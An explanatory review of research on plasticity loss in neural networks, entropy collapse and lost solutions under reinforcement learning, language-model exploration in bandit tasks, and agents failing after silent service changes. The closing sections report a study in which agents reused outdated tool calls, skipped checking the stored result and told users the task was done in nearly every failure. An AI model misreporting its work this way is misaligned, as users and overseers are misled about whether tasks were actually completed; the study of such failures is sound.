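A network consists of layers of units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result. At every step, the training procedure calculates each weight's gradient, which is how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. It then moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate controls how far. Long training could make these steps less useful in several ways.

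Some units can stop responding to input during training. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative. If its weights drift so far that the sum is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't affect its output. Liu and Mou (2026) explain in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that the unit's gradient is then also zero, so training never adjusts it again.

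Weights also tend to grow, so each step becomes smaller relative to them. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as an effective learning rate. In a network whose output stays the same when all its weights double, this rate is η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. Doubling the weights cuts the effective rate to a quarter. With Adam, a popular training method that scales the step for each weight, the effective rate is η/‖θ‖, so doubling the weights halves it.

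A network may also lose rank, the number of independent patterns that a layer's units can represent. If a hundred units always rise and fall together, they give the next layer no more information than one unit would, so the network has fewer patterns to use when it has to learn a new task.

Finally, the loss can become more sharply curved around the current weights, so that the same learning rate η makes training overshoot the minimum. With a single weight *w* and a loss of ½*hw*², where *h* is the sharpness, each gradient step multiplies *w* by 1 − η*h*. If η is 0.1, *w* halves at every step when *h* is 5, but when *h* is 30, each step turns *w* into −2*w* and quadruples the loss.

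None of these signs is conclusive. Wang and colleagues proved that a network can have nearly full rank and still be unable to learn a particular task. With 100 inputs, for example, their network has a rank of 98 but gives two of the inputs the same internal response. If the new task requires opposite answers for exactly those two, the network never improves, whatever the learning rate. A sufficiently wide network with random weights will almost certainly learn most of the same task in one step.

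### Early findings in smaller networks

Psychologists reported plasticity loss in simple networks around 2000, but the modern work began with the practical question of whether, when training data arrives in batches, a developer should keep training the existing network on everything collected so far or start again from random weights. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared the two. According to *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), the network that kept training did significantly worse than the one that started again, although both had access to the same data. Liu and Mou add that the previously trained network converged faster on its training data and did worse on new examples.

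The best-known account of this problem in reinforcement learning is Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues' *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Lyle and colleagues use "primacy bias" for cases where early data keeps a network from generalizing well on later tasks, and "plasticity loss" for cases where it can't even fit its new training data. Many other researchers use "plasticity loss" for both.

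Dohare and colleagues made the most thorough case that neural networks lose the ability to learn as training goes on. In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses, then two others, and so on through thousands of tasks of similar difficulty. On the early tasks it got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th task it did at best slightly better than a linear network, the simplest kind, and with some settings it did worse.

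In another of their experiments, a network learned to recognize five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, and kept access to the earlier images throughout. After each addition, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes the first network's accuracy began to fall relative to that of the network trained from scratch. With all 100 classes, it was 5% lower.

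They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the friction never changed, its performance still collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and by 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Training can become unstable even in a stable environment because the robot's own behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from.

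Methods that kept the weights small or continually reset little-used units largely prevented these declines, so plasticity loss is not an unavoidable result of long training.

OpenAI Five, a much larger system that played the team video game Dota 2, is a more ambiguous case. Its developers changed the game environment and the network many times during training, and carried the weights over each time. At the end, they trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final environment. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that Rerun used about 20% of the original's resources and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun was still improving when the developers stopped training it.

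OpenAI Five's history may not explain why it lost to Rerun, which had other advantages. Rerun trained on the final version of the game from the start, using code and settings the developers had worked out during the first run, while OpenAI Five had spent much of its training on earlier versions. To isolate the effect of OpenAI Five's history, the developers would have had to keep training it in the final environment for as long as Rerun, with the same settings. The practical lesson for them was that starting again took relatively few resources once the environment had stopped changing.

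### Eight languages and a test in Vietnamese

Experiments on image sorting and simulated ants do not show whether language models lose plasticity when they learn from real text. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested this at the AI company Zyphra in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (weights), not counting those that represent the vocabulary.

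Each model was trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, in blocks of 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and then returned to English. One cycle was 40 billion tokens, and training lasted up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarded the copy. The original was never trained on Vietnamese, so the language was new to every copy.

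They scored each copy by the area under its loss curve, which is smaller if the loss falls sooner. With *A*ₖ as the area after cycle *k*, the percentage change since the first cycle is

100 × (*A*ₖ / *A*₁ − 1),

and a positive number means that the model now learns Vietnamese less efficiently.

At first, training on other languages mostly helped. The 53-million-parameter model improved on its first score by 0.5% before it started to decline, and the 314-million-parameter model improved by more than 1.5%. But every model eventually began to get worse. The two smallest started to decline right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh.

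To find these turning points more precisely, the researchers tested the models more often, smoothed the results and took the lowest point of each curve as the onset. They then fitted the formula

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of blocks before the onset. The formula fits only roughly:

| Parameters | Observed onset (blocks) | Onset by the formula (blocks) |
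|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

For a model with one billion parameters, plasticity loss would begin after about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269 = 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion parameters, it would begin after about 1,800 blocks, or 9 trillion tokens. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the time before onset by about 1.8, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that larger models delay plasticity loss with diminishing returns.

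The evidence for diminishing returns is weaker than it looks, because the exponent has a standard error of about 0.10, so a value of 1, where doubling model size doubles the onset, is still plausible. The uncertainty also grows with extrapolation. At one billion parameters, three times the size of the largest model tested, a 95% confidence interval around the fitted power law runs from about 0.8 to 4.2 trillion tokens. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well and predicts an onset of 372 blocks at that size, although it did worse at predicting models left out of the fit.

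The measured losses are small. The last language a model trained on could shift its Vietnamese score by about 2%, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that such shifts often hid the effect of plasticity loss. The onset of plasticity loss is also only the point where the model learned best. The 27-million-parameter model reached it after 80 billion tokens, but it still learned Vietnamese better than it had after the first cycle until it had trained on 320 billion. Falling below that earlier score does not show that it learned worse than an untrained model would.

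The decline also occurred without switching between languages. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models also eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model did worse than its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages switched, which suggests that the constant mixture slowed the decline without preventing it.

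The researchers looked for the suspected causes inside the models and found none that fitted every case. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of such units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while learning kept deteriorating. Weights generally grew, yet in the 106-million-parameter model they shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, as its learning was getting worse. Weight growth may still matter. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite Han, Bordt and colleagues' *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) for the finding that holding weights down more strongly can make a model more adaptable, even though the model then does worse in its original training.

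### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge body of general text, then fine-tune it for a purpose such as following instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether more pretraining always helps. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one on the same data.

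Before fine-tuning, versions of OLMo-1B with more pretraining performed better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it was no better than a version with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It appeared in OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, but they did not find it in OLMo's seven-billion-parameter models with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

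Both results are compatible with the onset formula, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out. This supports the formula only weakly, because the interval at one billion parameters is so wide and the two studies measured different things. Springer and colleagues tested the models on their old abilities as well as the new one. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, the new skill kept improving with more pretraining, while some old skills declined. The loss of old skills is forgetting, so only the decline in following instructions might be plasticity loss.

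Their explanation is that pretraining makes a model increasingly sensitive to changes in its weights. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models and found that it did more damage the longer the model had trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Early in pretraining, the model's improvement outweighs its added sensitivity, so the fine-tuned model gets better. Later it no longer does, and the fine-tuned model gets worse.

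Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, explain the sensitivity by the sharpness of the loss, meaning how strongly it curves around the model's weights. Training is stable only while sharpness stays below about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in a sharper region. In SmolLM3-3B, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply when the developers reduced it. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

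This evidence is a correlation in existing models, and the length of training may also matter. Springer and colleagues' small models all ended with a learning rate of zero, but those trained for longer were more sensitive. Longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so it is hard to separate the effect of training length from the effect of low learning rates.

Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic, because the same fine-tuning changes them more, whereas Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count overtraining as plasticity loss. The remedy depends on whether such a model is too rigid or too easily disturbed. A smaller learning rate in fine-tuning protects a sensitive model's old skills but would slow a rigid model's learning further. A falling learning rate also can't explain the Vietnamese results, since the Zyphra models trained at a constant rate after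 a short warm-up. The two studies may well have found different problems.

### Abrupt and gradual change

Most experiments on plasticity switch tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou tested how much of the loss of plasticity comes from the abruptness. In one of their setups, a small network memorizes random labels for images of handwritten digits, then new random labels for the same images, and so on. With abrupt switches, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

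In the gradual version, each old label becomes uncertain before the new one replaces it. For example, a label might go from "certainly a 3" to "equally likely to be any digit" and then to "certainly an 8". The network still lost much of its accuracy when each step covered half of the transition, but its accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout when each step covered a fiftieth. A small language model learning a series of ciphers also benefited when examples of the new cipher gradually replaced examples of the old one.

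Liu and Mou propose that an abrupt switch can leave the weights in a poor region that training can't easily escape. If the task changes slightly, the best weights move slightly too, and training can follow them. They proved this for an idealized version of the problem, and in two of their experiments the sharpness stayed lower under gradual change. But their networks were small and their tasks synthetic. When they shuffled the pixels of images instead, accuracy on new images fell by only about ten percentage points even with abrupt switches, probably because the network could reuse some of what it had learned.

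The way into a new task also matters for larger models. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned the same OLMo-1B model that had shown overtraining, but phased in the change. They minimized

(1 − α) × *old loss* + α × *new loss*,

and raised α steadily from 0 to 1 early in fine-tuning. With an abrupt switch, results again got worse with longer pretraining. With a gradual one they held steady or improved, and the best result on one of the two instruction datasets came from the most heavily pretrained version. Mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data helped too.

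Patil and colleagues also looked at what changes inside a network. If a new task only shuffles the pixels of the images, the network could in principle adapt by changing only its first layer. With a gradual switch, the first layer mostly did adapt, and it passed on much the same signals as before. With an abrupt switch, those signals changed far more, which disrupted later layers that didn't need to change. Keeping the old task in the mixture throughout training was harmful because it prevented the network from adapting fully to the new one.

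Gradual change seems to remove much of the damage in these experiments. But the Zyphra models that read a constant mixture also declined, even though they never went through a switch in training. They first faced an abrupt switch in the test, when Vietnamese replaced everything else at once. So the decline could mean that long training makes a model worse at coping with abrupt switches in particular. Phasing in the Vietnamese, as Patil and colleagues phased in instructions, would have tested this.

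The findings on gradual change are only partly reassuring about regime changes, which happen all at once, as when a calendar service renames a field. But a developer who retrains an agent after such a change can still introduce the new data gradually.

### Agents whose weights are frozen

An agent with frozen weights can't lose plasticity through use. The calendar agent had the same weights whether or not it had made an earlier booking, so plasticity loss can't explain why it failed only when it had made one.

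Plasticity matters when developers train a model again, for instance on a changed set of tools. A heavily trained model might learn the new tools less well or lose more of its other skills. Developers could instead go back to an earlier saved version or start from scratch, though Dohare and colleagues note that starting from scratch may cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

None of these experiments measured how well a model adapts within a conversation or through stored notes. A model might be slow to learn Vietnamese from further training and still follow a new tool definition well, or the reverse.

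Modern agents also go through extensive reinforcement learning, but there is little evidence on how this affects their ability to keep learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, studied the training step before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics solutions for either two passes or 32. After 32 passes, the model answered slightly more questions correctly on a standard mathematics test (15.8% against 15.2%), but it then gained much less from reinforcement learning.

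The model had also come to put nearly all its probability on a single next token. Reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing the different answers it produces, so there is little to compare when the answers hardly vary. This is closer to a competency trap than the Vietnamese results are, because the model's skill at familiar answers limits how often it tries better ones. The test score did not reveal this problem, since the model with less room to improve scored higher.

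Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a language model learns less well after a long run of reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues' results with a robot suggest that it could, but the robot's network was small and started from random weights. Researchers could test this directly by taking versions of an agent from early and late in its reinforcement learning, giving both the same training on a changed tool, and comparing how fast they improve and how much they forget about other tasks.

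## Do trained language-model agents keep exploring?

The model that studied the same mathematics solutions 32 times gained little from reinforcement learning because its answers hardly varied. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's answers by itself. Researchers track this with policy entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

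where *p* is the probability of each token. They average this over many positions in the model's answers. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, about 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%, and zero when the model is certain.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems that software could mark. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Entropy then kept falling towards zero while scores levelled off.

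### Why reward narrows a model's choices

Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, so its entropy is 0.50. If A is correct, a training step might raise A's probability to 90%, lowering entropy to 0.33. If B is correct, a step might raise B's probability to 30%, increasing entropy to 0.61. Cui and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified model: entropy falls when the answers that earn above-average rewards are mostly ones the model already favours. This was usually the case in their experiments, because the models' likely answers were right more often than their unlikely ones.

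Some narrowing is part of learning. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the highest entropy a model can have falls as its average reward rises. If 10 of 100 possible answers are correct, a model that picks at random has an entropy of 4.6 and is right 10% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time can have an entropy of at most 2.8. A model that is always right can still have an entropy of 2.3 if it chooses evenly among the ten correct answers, so success doesn't require giving up every alternative.

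Narrowing can also have causes other than success. Many training methods use clipping, which limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the limit on raising probabilities reduces entropy and the limit on lowering them increases it, even when rewards are random.

A competency trap can follow once a model's choices have narrowed. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the model answered each problem eight times per round. A method it used 2% of the time would appear in about 15% of these groups of eight, but one it used 0.1% of the time would appear in fewer than 1%. The researchers also left out problems where all eight answers were right, because these left nothing for the training to compare. If a clumsy method always worked on a problem, the model would therefore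 learn nothing more about that problem. For example, an agent that books a weekly meeting through 52 separate calls could go through such training without changing its method.

### What happens when entropy runs out

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the relation between entropy and score in their experiments:

*R* = −*a* e^*H* + *b*,

where *R* is the score on test problems, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, the score reaches its ceiling, *b* − *a*. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7, for example, the score is about 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. A model that has used up most of its entropy has little left to gain, however long the training continues.

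After fitting the formula to the first 36 steps for one family of models, Cui and colleagues predicted scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. They don't consider the formula universal, since researchers using other models or data have seen different patterns. They also think the ceiling comes from how entropy behaves in language models rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

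verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide in a training program's documentation, describes a method for keeping entropy up by limiting the updates that reduce it most. It reports that one version kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary training did. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 45.8 to 52.2 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.6 to 40.6 for the seven-billion-parameter model.

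More recent results suggest that entropy is a poor guide to performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its seven-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of the problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 77.2% for the best method. A model trained with another of Cui and colleagues' entropy-preserving methods fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Keeping entropy up can evidently help, but it doesn't guarantee good results or stable training.

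### Does training lose solutions or find new ones?

A model's average score can rise while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. Researchers measure that range with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Its average single-attempt success rate rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts per problem, pass@*k* falls from about 96% to 50%, because the untrained model would probably have solved the second problem at least once.

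Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it solved on another test and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.

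Some researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. But ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia paper, reported that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve problems that its base model failed to solve even with many attempts.

Studies from 2026 suggest that both effects occur. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate on a single attempt kept rising. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems can fall even as the model learns to solve new ones.

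Some of those gains may be smaller than they look. The researchers counted a problem as unsolvable if the base model failed it 256 times, but a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A second experiment provides better evidence. They trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, and this raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

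The losses seem to fall mainly on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that a training method designed to protect such problems got most of its advantage from preserving the model's ability to solve them, though the paper tested only one family of models on two mathematics tests. Researchers also still disagree about how deep the changes go. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's final choice of output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

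Reinforcement learning now appears able to do more than sharpen existing abilities, but it can still make a model lose some of its rarer solutions. That loss could matter more after an abrupt change, when a rare solution may be the only one that works. These studies don't test that possibility because their problems stay the same.

### Greedy choices in bandit tasks

Policy entropy measures how random a learner's choices are, but a learner can explore without choosing randomly. A UCB method always makes the same choice from the same record, so its entropy is zero, yet it still tries every option. A language-model agent could likewise explore by searching the documentation while giving each token of the search command a probability near one. Researchers therefore have to observe what agents try to find out whether they explore.

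Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave bandit tasks to three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With ten options and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried four options on average and the larger two tried 6.5. They rarely tried anything new after the first ten rounds and kept choosing the best option they had found.

The largest model often did this even when it had worked out that another option was better to try. The researchers asked it to write out a UCB method, calculate the values and then choose. It identified the right option 87% of the time. In those cases, it still picked the best of the options it had already tried 58% of the time, and the right one only 21%.

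The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action had earned low rewards. The more often the action appeared, the more strongly the model favored it. The largest model mostly avoided this.

Reinforcement learning on these tasks made the smallest model explore more, raising the share of options it tried by 12 percentage points after an initial dip. A bonus for trying new options raised it further. These results probably differ from the narrowing that Cui and colleagues saw because a discovery in the bandit tasks could increase rewards in the remaining rounds, while a mathematics problem rewards only the final answer. Making the largest model try every option once at the start brought it close to UCB, so it was better at using evidence than at gathering it.

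Newer models can do much better on simple versions of the task. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B on a task with three options. Both models roughly matched a standard UCB method when the options had meaningless names. But when the researchers labelled the worst option "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose from about 16% of the maximum to between 71% and 90%, and Gemini's rose from 15% to at most 27%. The models also explored much more when rewards were negative, so an agent may stop exploring because its first result looks good.

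Larger searches are still difficult for language models. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated candidates. On the main version of the task, simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38% of their measurements to retest candidates. Opus 4.7 used 75% this way, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%. All five models ended with a worse candidate than a basic scripted strategy did.

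The heavy re-testers returned to familiar candidates partly because they had trouble proposing new ones. They had to name each new candidate themselves, and the simulation rejected most of their suggestions. When they received a list of untried candidates, they re-tested less. The models used little or no extended reasoning in this experiment, so the results may understate what they can do.

### AdaExploreBench: hidden rules that change

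These bandit and measurement tasks don't change partway through. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) combines free exploration with an unannounced change. In each of its 256 episodes, an agent makes decisions in a setting such as finance or manufacturing. It sees eight facts about each case and chooses among four actions, ordered from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule based on three of the facts determines the reward for each action.

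The agent handles 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it can design up to 16 test cases and see how every action would score. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, one of the three relevant facts stops mattering, a new one replaces it, and the effect of one of the other two reverses. The agent keeps its test results and past scores, but by default it can no longer see the cases it has already decided.

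The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for nearly correct choices. It is

(*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

where *p* is the agent's average payoff on a scale from the worst action (0) to the best (1), and *b* is what random choice would earn. If random choice earns 0.4 and the agent earns 0.8, it scores 67%.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different tests per episode | Same account of the rule before and after the change |
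|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 33.3% |

The last column comes from asking agents, just before the change and again at the end, which facts mattered and in which direction. Across all models, agents gave the same answers both times in 36.3% of eligible episodes. They were better at noticing that a new fact mattered than that a familiar fact's effect had reversed. In a factory-scheduling episode, GPT-6 Sol ran two tests that differed only in whether a production line was speeding up or slowing down. The results showed that this fact now had the opposite effect, but the agent still reported the old direction at the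 end.

The six models that had been doing clearly better than chance dropped by an average of 26.9 percentage points in the first batch after the change. All six recovered partly, but in the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

Across six models, removing the change raised calibrated accuracy by an average of 6.2 points, and leaving past cases and their results in view raised it by 9.4. Across all seven models that took these extra tests, the average gains were 5.3 and 10.3 points. The gains varied widely between models. When the rule stayed the same, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol gained less than one. With past cases in view, Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.9 points. It ran less than half as many tests and almost never repeated an old one after the change, so it may have relied on outdated evidence.

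More testing did not reliably mean better results. The models that tested most were generally the stronger ones, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the most tests and came third. When agents had to test before every batch, the average number of different tests rose from about 43 to 63 across the seven models, yet scores changed little overall and GPT-6 Sol's fell by 7.9 points. Choosing informative tests and drawing the right conclusions from them probably matter more than the number of tests, although the researchers did not measure test quality directly.

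Weak exploration alone does not show that a long history caused it. Llama 3.1 8B ran only about five tests in a whole episode, so it was hardly exploring even before it had a record of success to rely on. Comparing agents whose rule changed with agents whose rule stayed the same doesn't isolate the effect of history either. The first group had to learn two rules in the time the second had for one, which would disadvantage even a learner with no old beliefs to give up.

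AdaExploreBench does not compare experienced agents with novices. In such a comparison, a new agent would start with the first batch after the change, without any earlier tests or scores, and would get the same cases and the same number of new tests as the experienced agent.

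## Does stored experience make an agent fail after a silent change?

Xu and colleagues, whose calendar agent kept writing "attendees", designed their study around a comparison with novices, which AdaExploreBench lacks. They made three small services (a calendar, a task list and a mail client), each in two versions that differ in one detail. In some pairs, a field or a set of values has a different name in each version. In others, a number has the same range but a different meaning, so that priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other, or day 0 is Monday in one and Sunday in the other. Real services have similar inconsistencies. Across the official reference for Todoist, a task manager, and two programs that connect agents to it, the highest priority is 1 in some places and 4 in others.

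An experienced agent completed one task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then received another of the same kind. The first task counted only if the service had stored the right result. The agent's experience was valid if both tasks ran on the same version of the service, and out of date if the service had changed in between. A novice received only the final task. All three groups had the same final tasks, and every change ran in both directions between versions, so one version being harder than the other can't explain the results.

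Xu and colleagues ran 12,624 episodes with six models. After a change, the service still acknowledged outdated calls, but the agent could always search the current documentation or read the stored record to see what its call had done.

### Experienced agents against novices

| Documentation and type of change | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete; a number changes its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
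| Complete; a number changes its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Complete; a field or value changes, and the tool definition lists the new one | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete; a field or value changes, and only the documentation lists the new one | 100% | 100% | 26% |

With incomplete documentation, an agent could learn that priority is a number from 1 to 4, but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest. Agents with out-of-date experience scored 40 points below novices. The adaptation gap was larger, at 77 points, but 37 of those points were just the lost advantage of valid experience. Novices relied on their own assumptions, so they always got the month right when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0.

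These agents could reasonably assume the rule still held, because the user's first request had stated it (for instance, that 4 is the highest priority) and nothing in the documentation contradicted it. When the documentation was complete, the right answer was already in the tool definition or could be found with one search. Novices nearly always used it, but agents with out-of-date experience still failed more than half the time.

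The averages also hide very large differences between models. These are the results with incomplete documentation:

| Model | Success without experience | Success with out-of-date experience | Share of experienced agents that read the record back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 85% | 40% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 52% | 1% | 1% |
| Inkling | 50% | 0% | 0% |
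| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 43% | 2% | 20% |

Every model did worse with out-of-date experience than with none. But Qwen3.8-Flash, which checked its work every time, lost only seven points, and none when the tool definition and documentation were both complete.

### From an old call to a false report

In most failures, the agent skipped the documentation, repeated its old call, didn't check what the service had stored, and told the user that the task was done.

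Novices searched the documentation before first changing the stored data in every run where they could find the fields nowhere else, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. At most 6% of experienced agents did so, whether or not their experience was valid. Even when the tool definition listed the new field or value, 69% of first calls used the old one. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent noticed that a field was missing from the current definition and used it anyway, reasoning: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

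In runs with complete documentation and detailed tool definitions, agents that made an outdated call and then read the record back to check the result succeeded in 94 of 97 cases. Those that didn't check failed in 183 of 184. Across all runs with complete documentation, agents reported that the task was done in 347 of 348 failures.

This is good evidence of something close to a competency trap, because earlier success reduced the agents' contact with the better procedure. It shows that experience can leave an agent worse off than a novice. But it covers only one task after each change, so it doesn't show how long an agent would take to recover. If the service kept acknowledging the agent's calls, the agent might not recover until a user complained about an empty guest list.

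### The Einstellung effect

Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jars. To get 100 units with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3, you fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several puzzles with the same solution, Luchins asked for 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. Many people used the long method again, although 23 − 3 gives the answer. People who hadn't done the earlier puzzles mostly found the short method.

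Luchins's long method still worked, so his experiment resembles a pure competency trap more than a silent change. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test (1948) is closer to a regime change. People sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, though they learn immediately when they sort a card wrongly.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Xu and colleagues cite a study of chess experts who kept attending to a familiar solution while they reported looking for a better one, so the calendar agents' stated reasons should perhaps be treated with caution too. Xu and colleagues claim only that the behaviour is similar and have not established why agents stop checking.

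### Where the experience is stored

An agent's history is often stored outside the current conversation, and the agent may need it to do its work. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested requests that depended on the earlier task. For example, a user might say which two people are on the review panel and later ask for a meeting "with my review panel". The agent's record of its experience was the conversation, a note it could see in later sessions, the three parts of such a note that best matched the request, or a saved script with a note.

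| Form of memory | Success with valid experience | Success with out-of-date experience | Searched documentation first when out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 2% |
| Whole note | 99% | 72% | 24% |
| Matching parts of the note | 96% | 76% | 34% |
| Saved script and note | 91% | 61% | 27% |

Agents with out-of-date experience did much better than agents with none, which succeeded in only 3% to 10% of these tasks. In at least 95% of runs, the agents with out-of-date experience put the right content, such as the right participants, in their first call. Their knowledge of how to send that content was out of date. Wiping the memory after an update would have removed their correct knowledge of what to send along with the outdated knowledge of how to send it.

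Notes did less damage than the full conversation, which fits what Hu and colleagues found with household agents. A log of putting an object somewhere shows the agent taking it, carrying it and putting it down, with no cleaning step. An agent that follows this log when the task requires a clean object will fail. The old logs lowered success by 26 points on tasks that the agent couldn't solve without memory, but raised it by about five points on tasks it could already solve.

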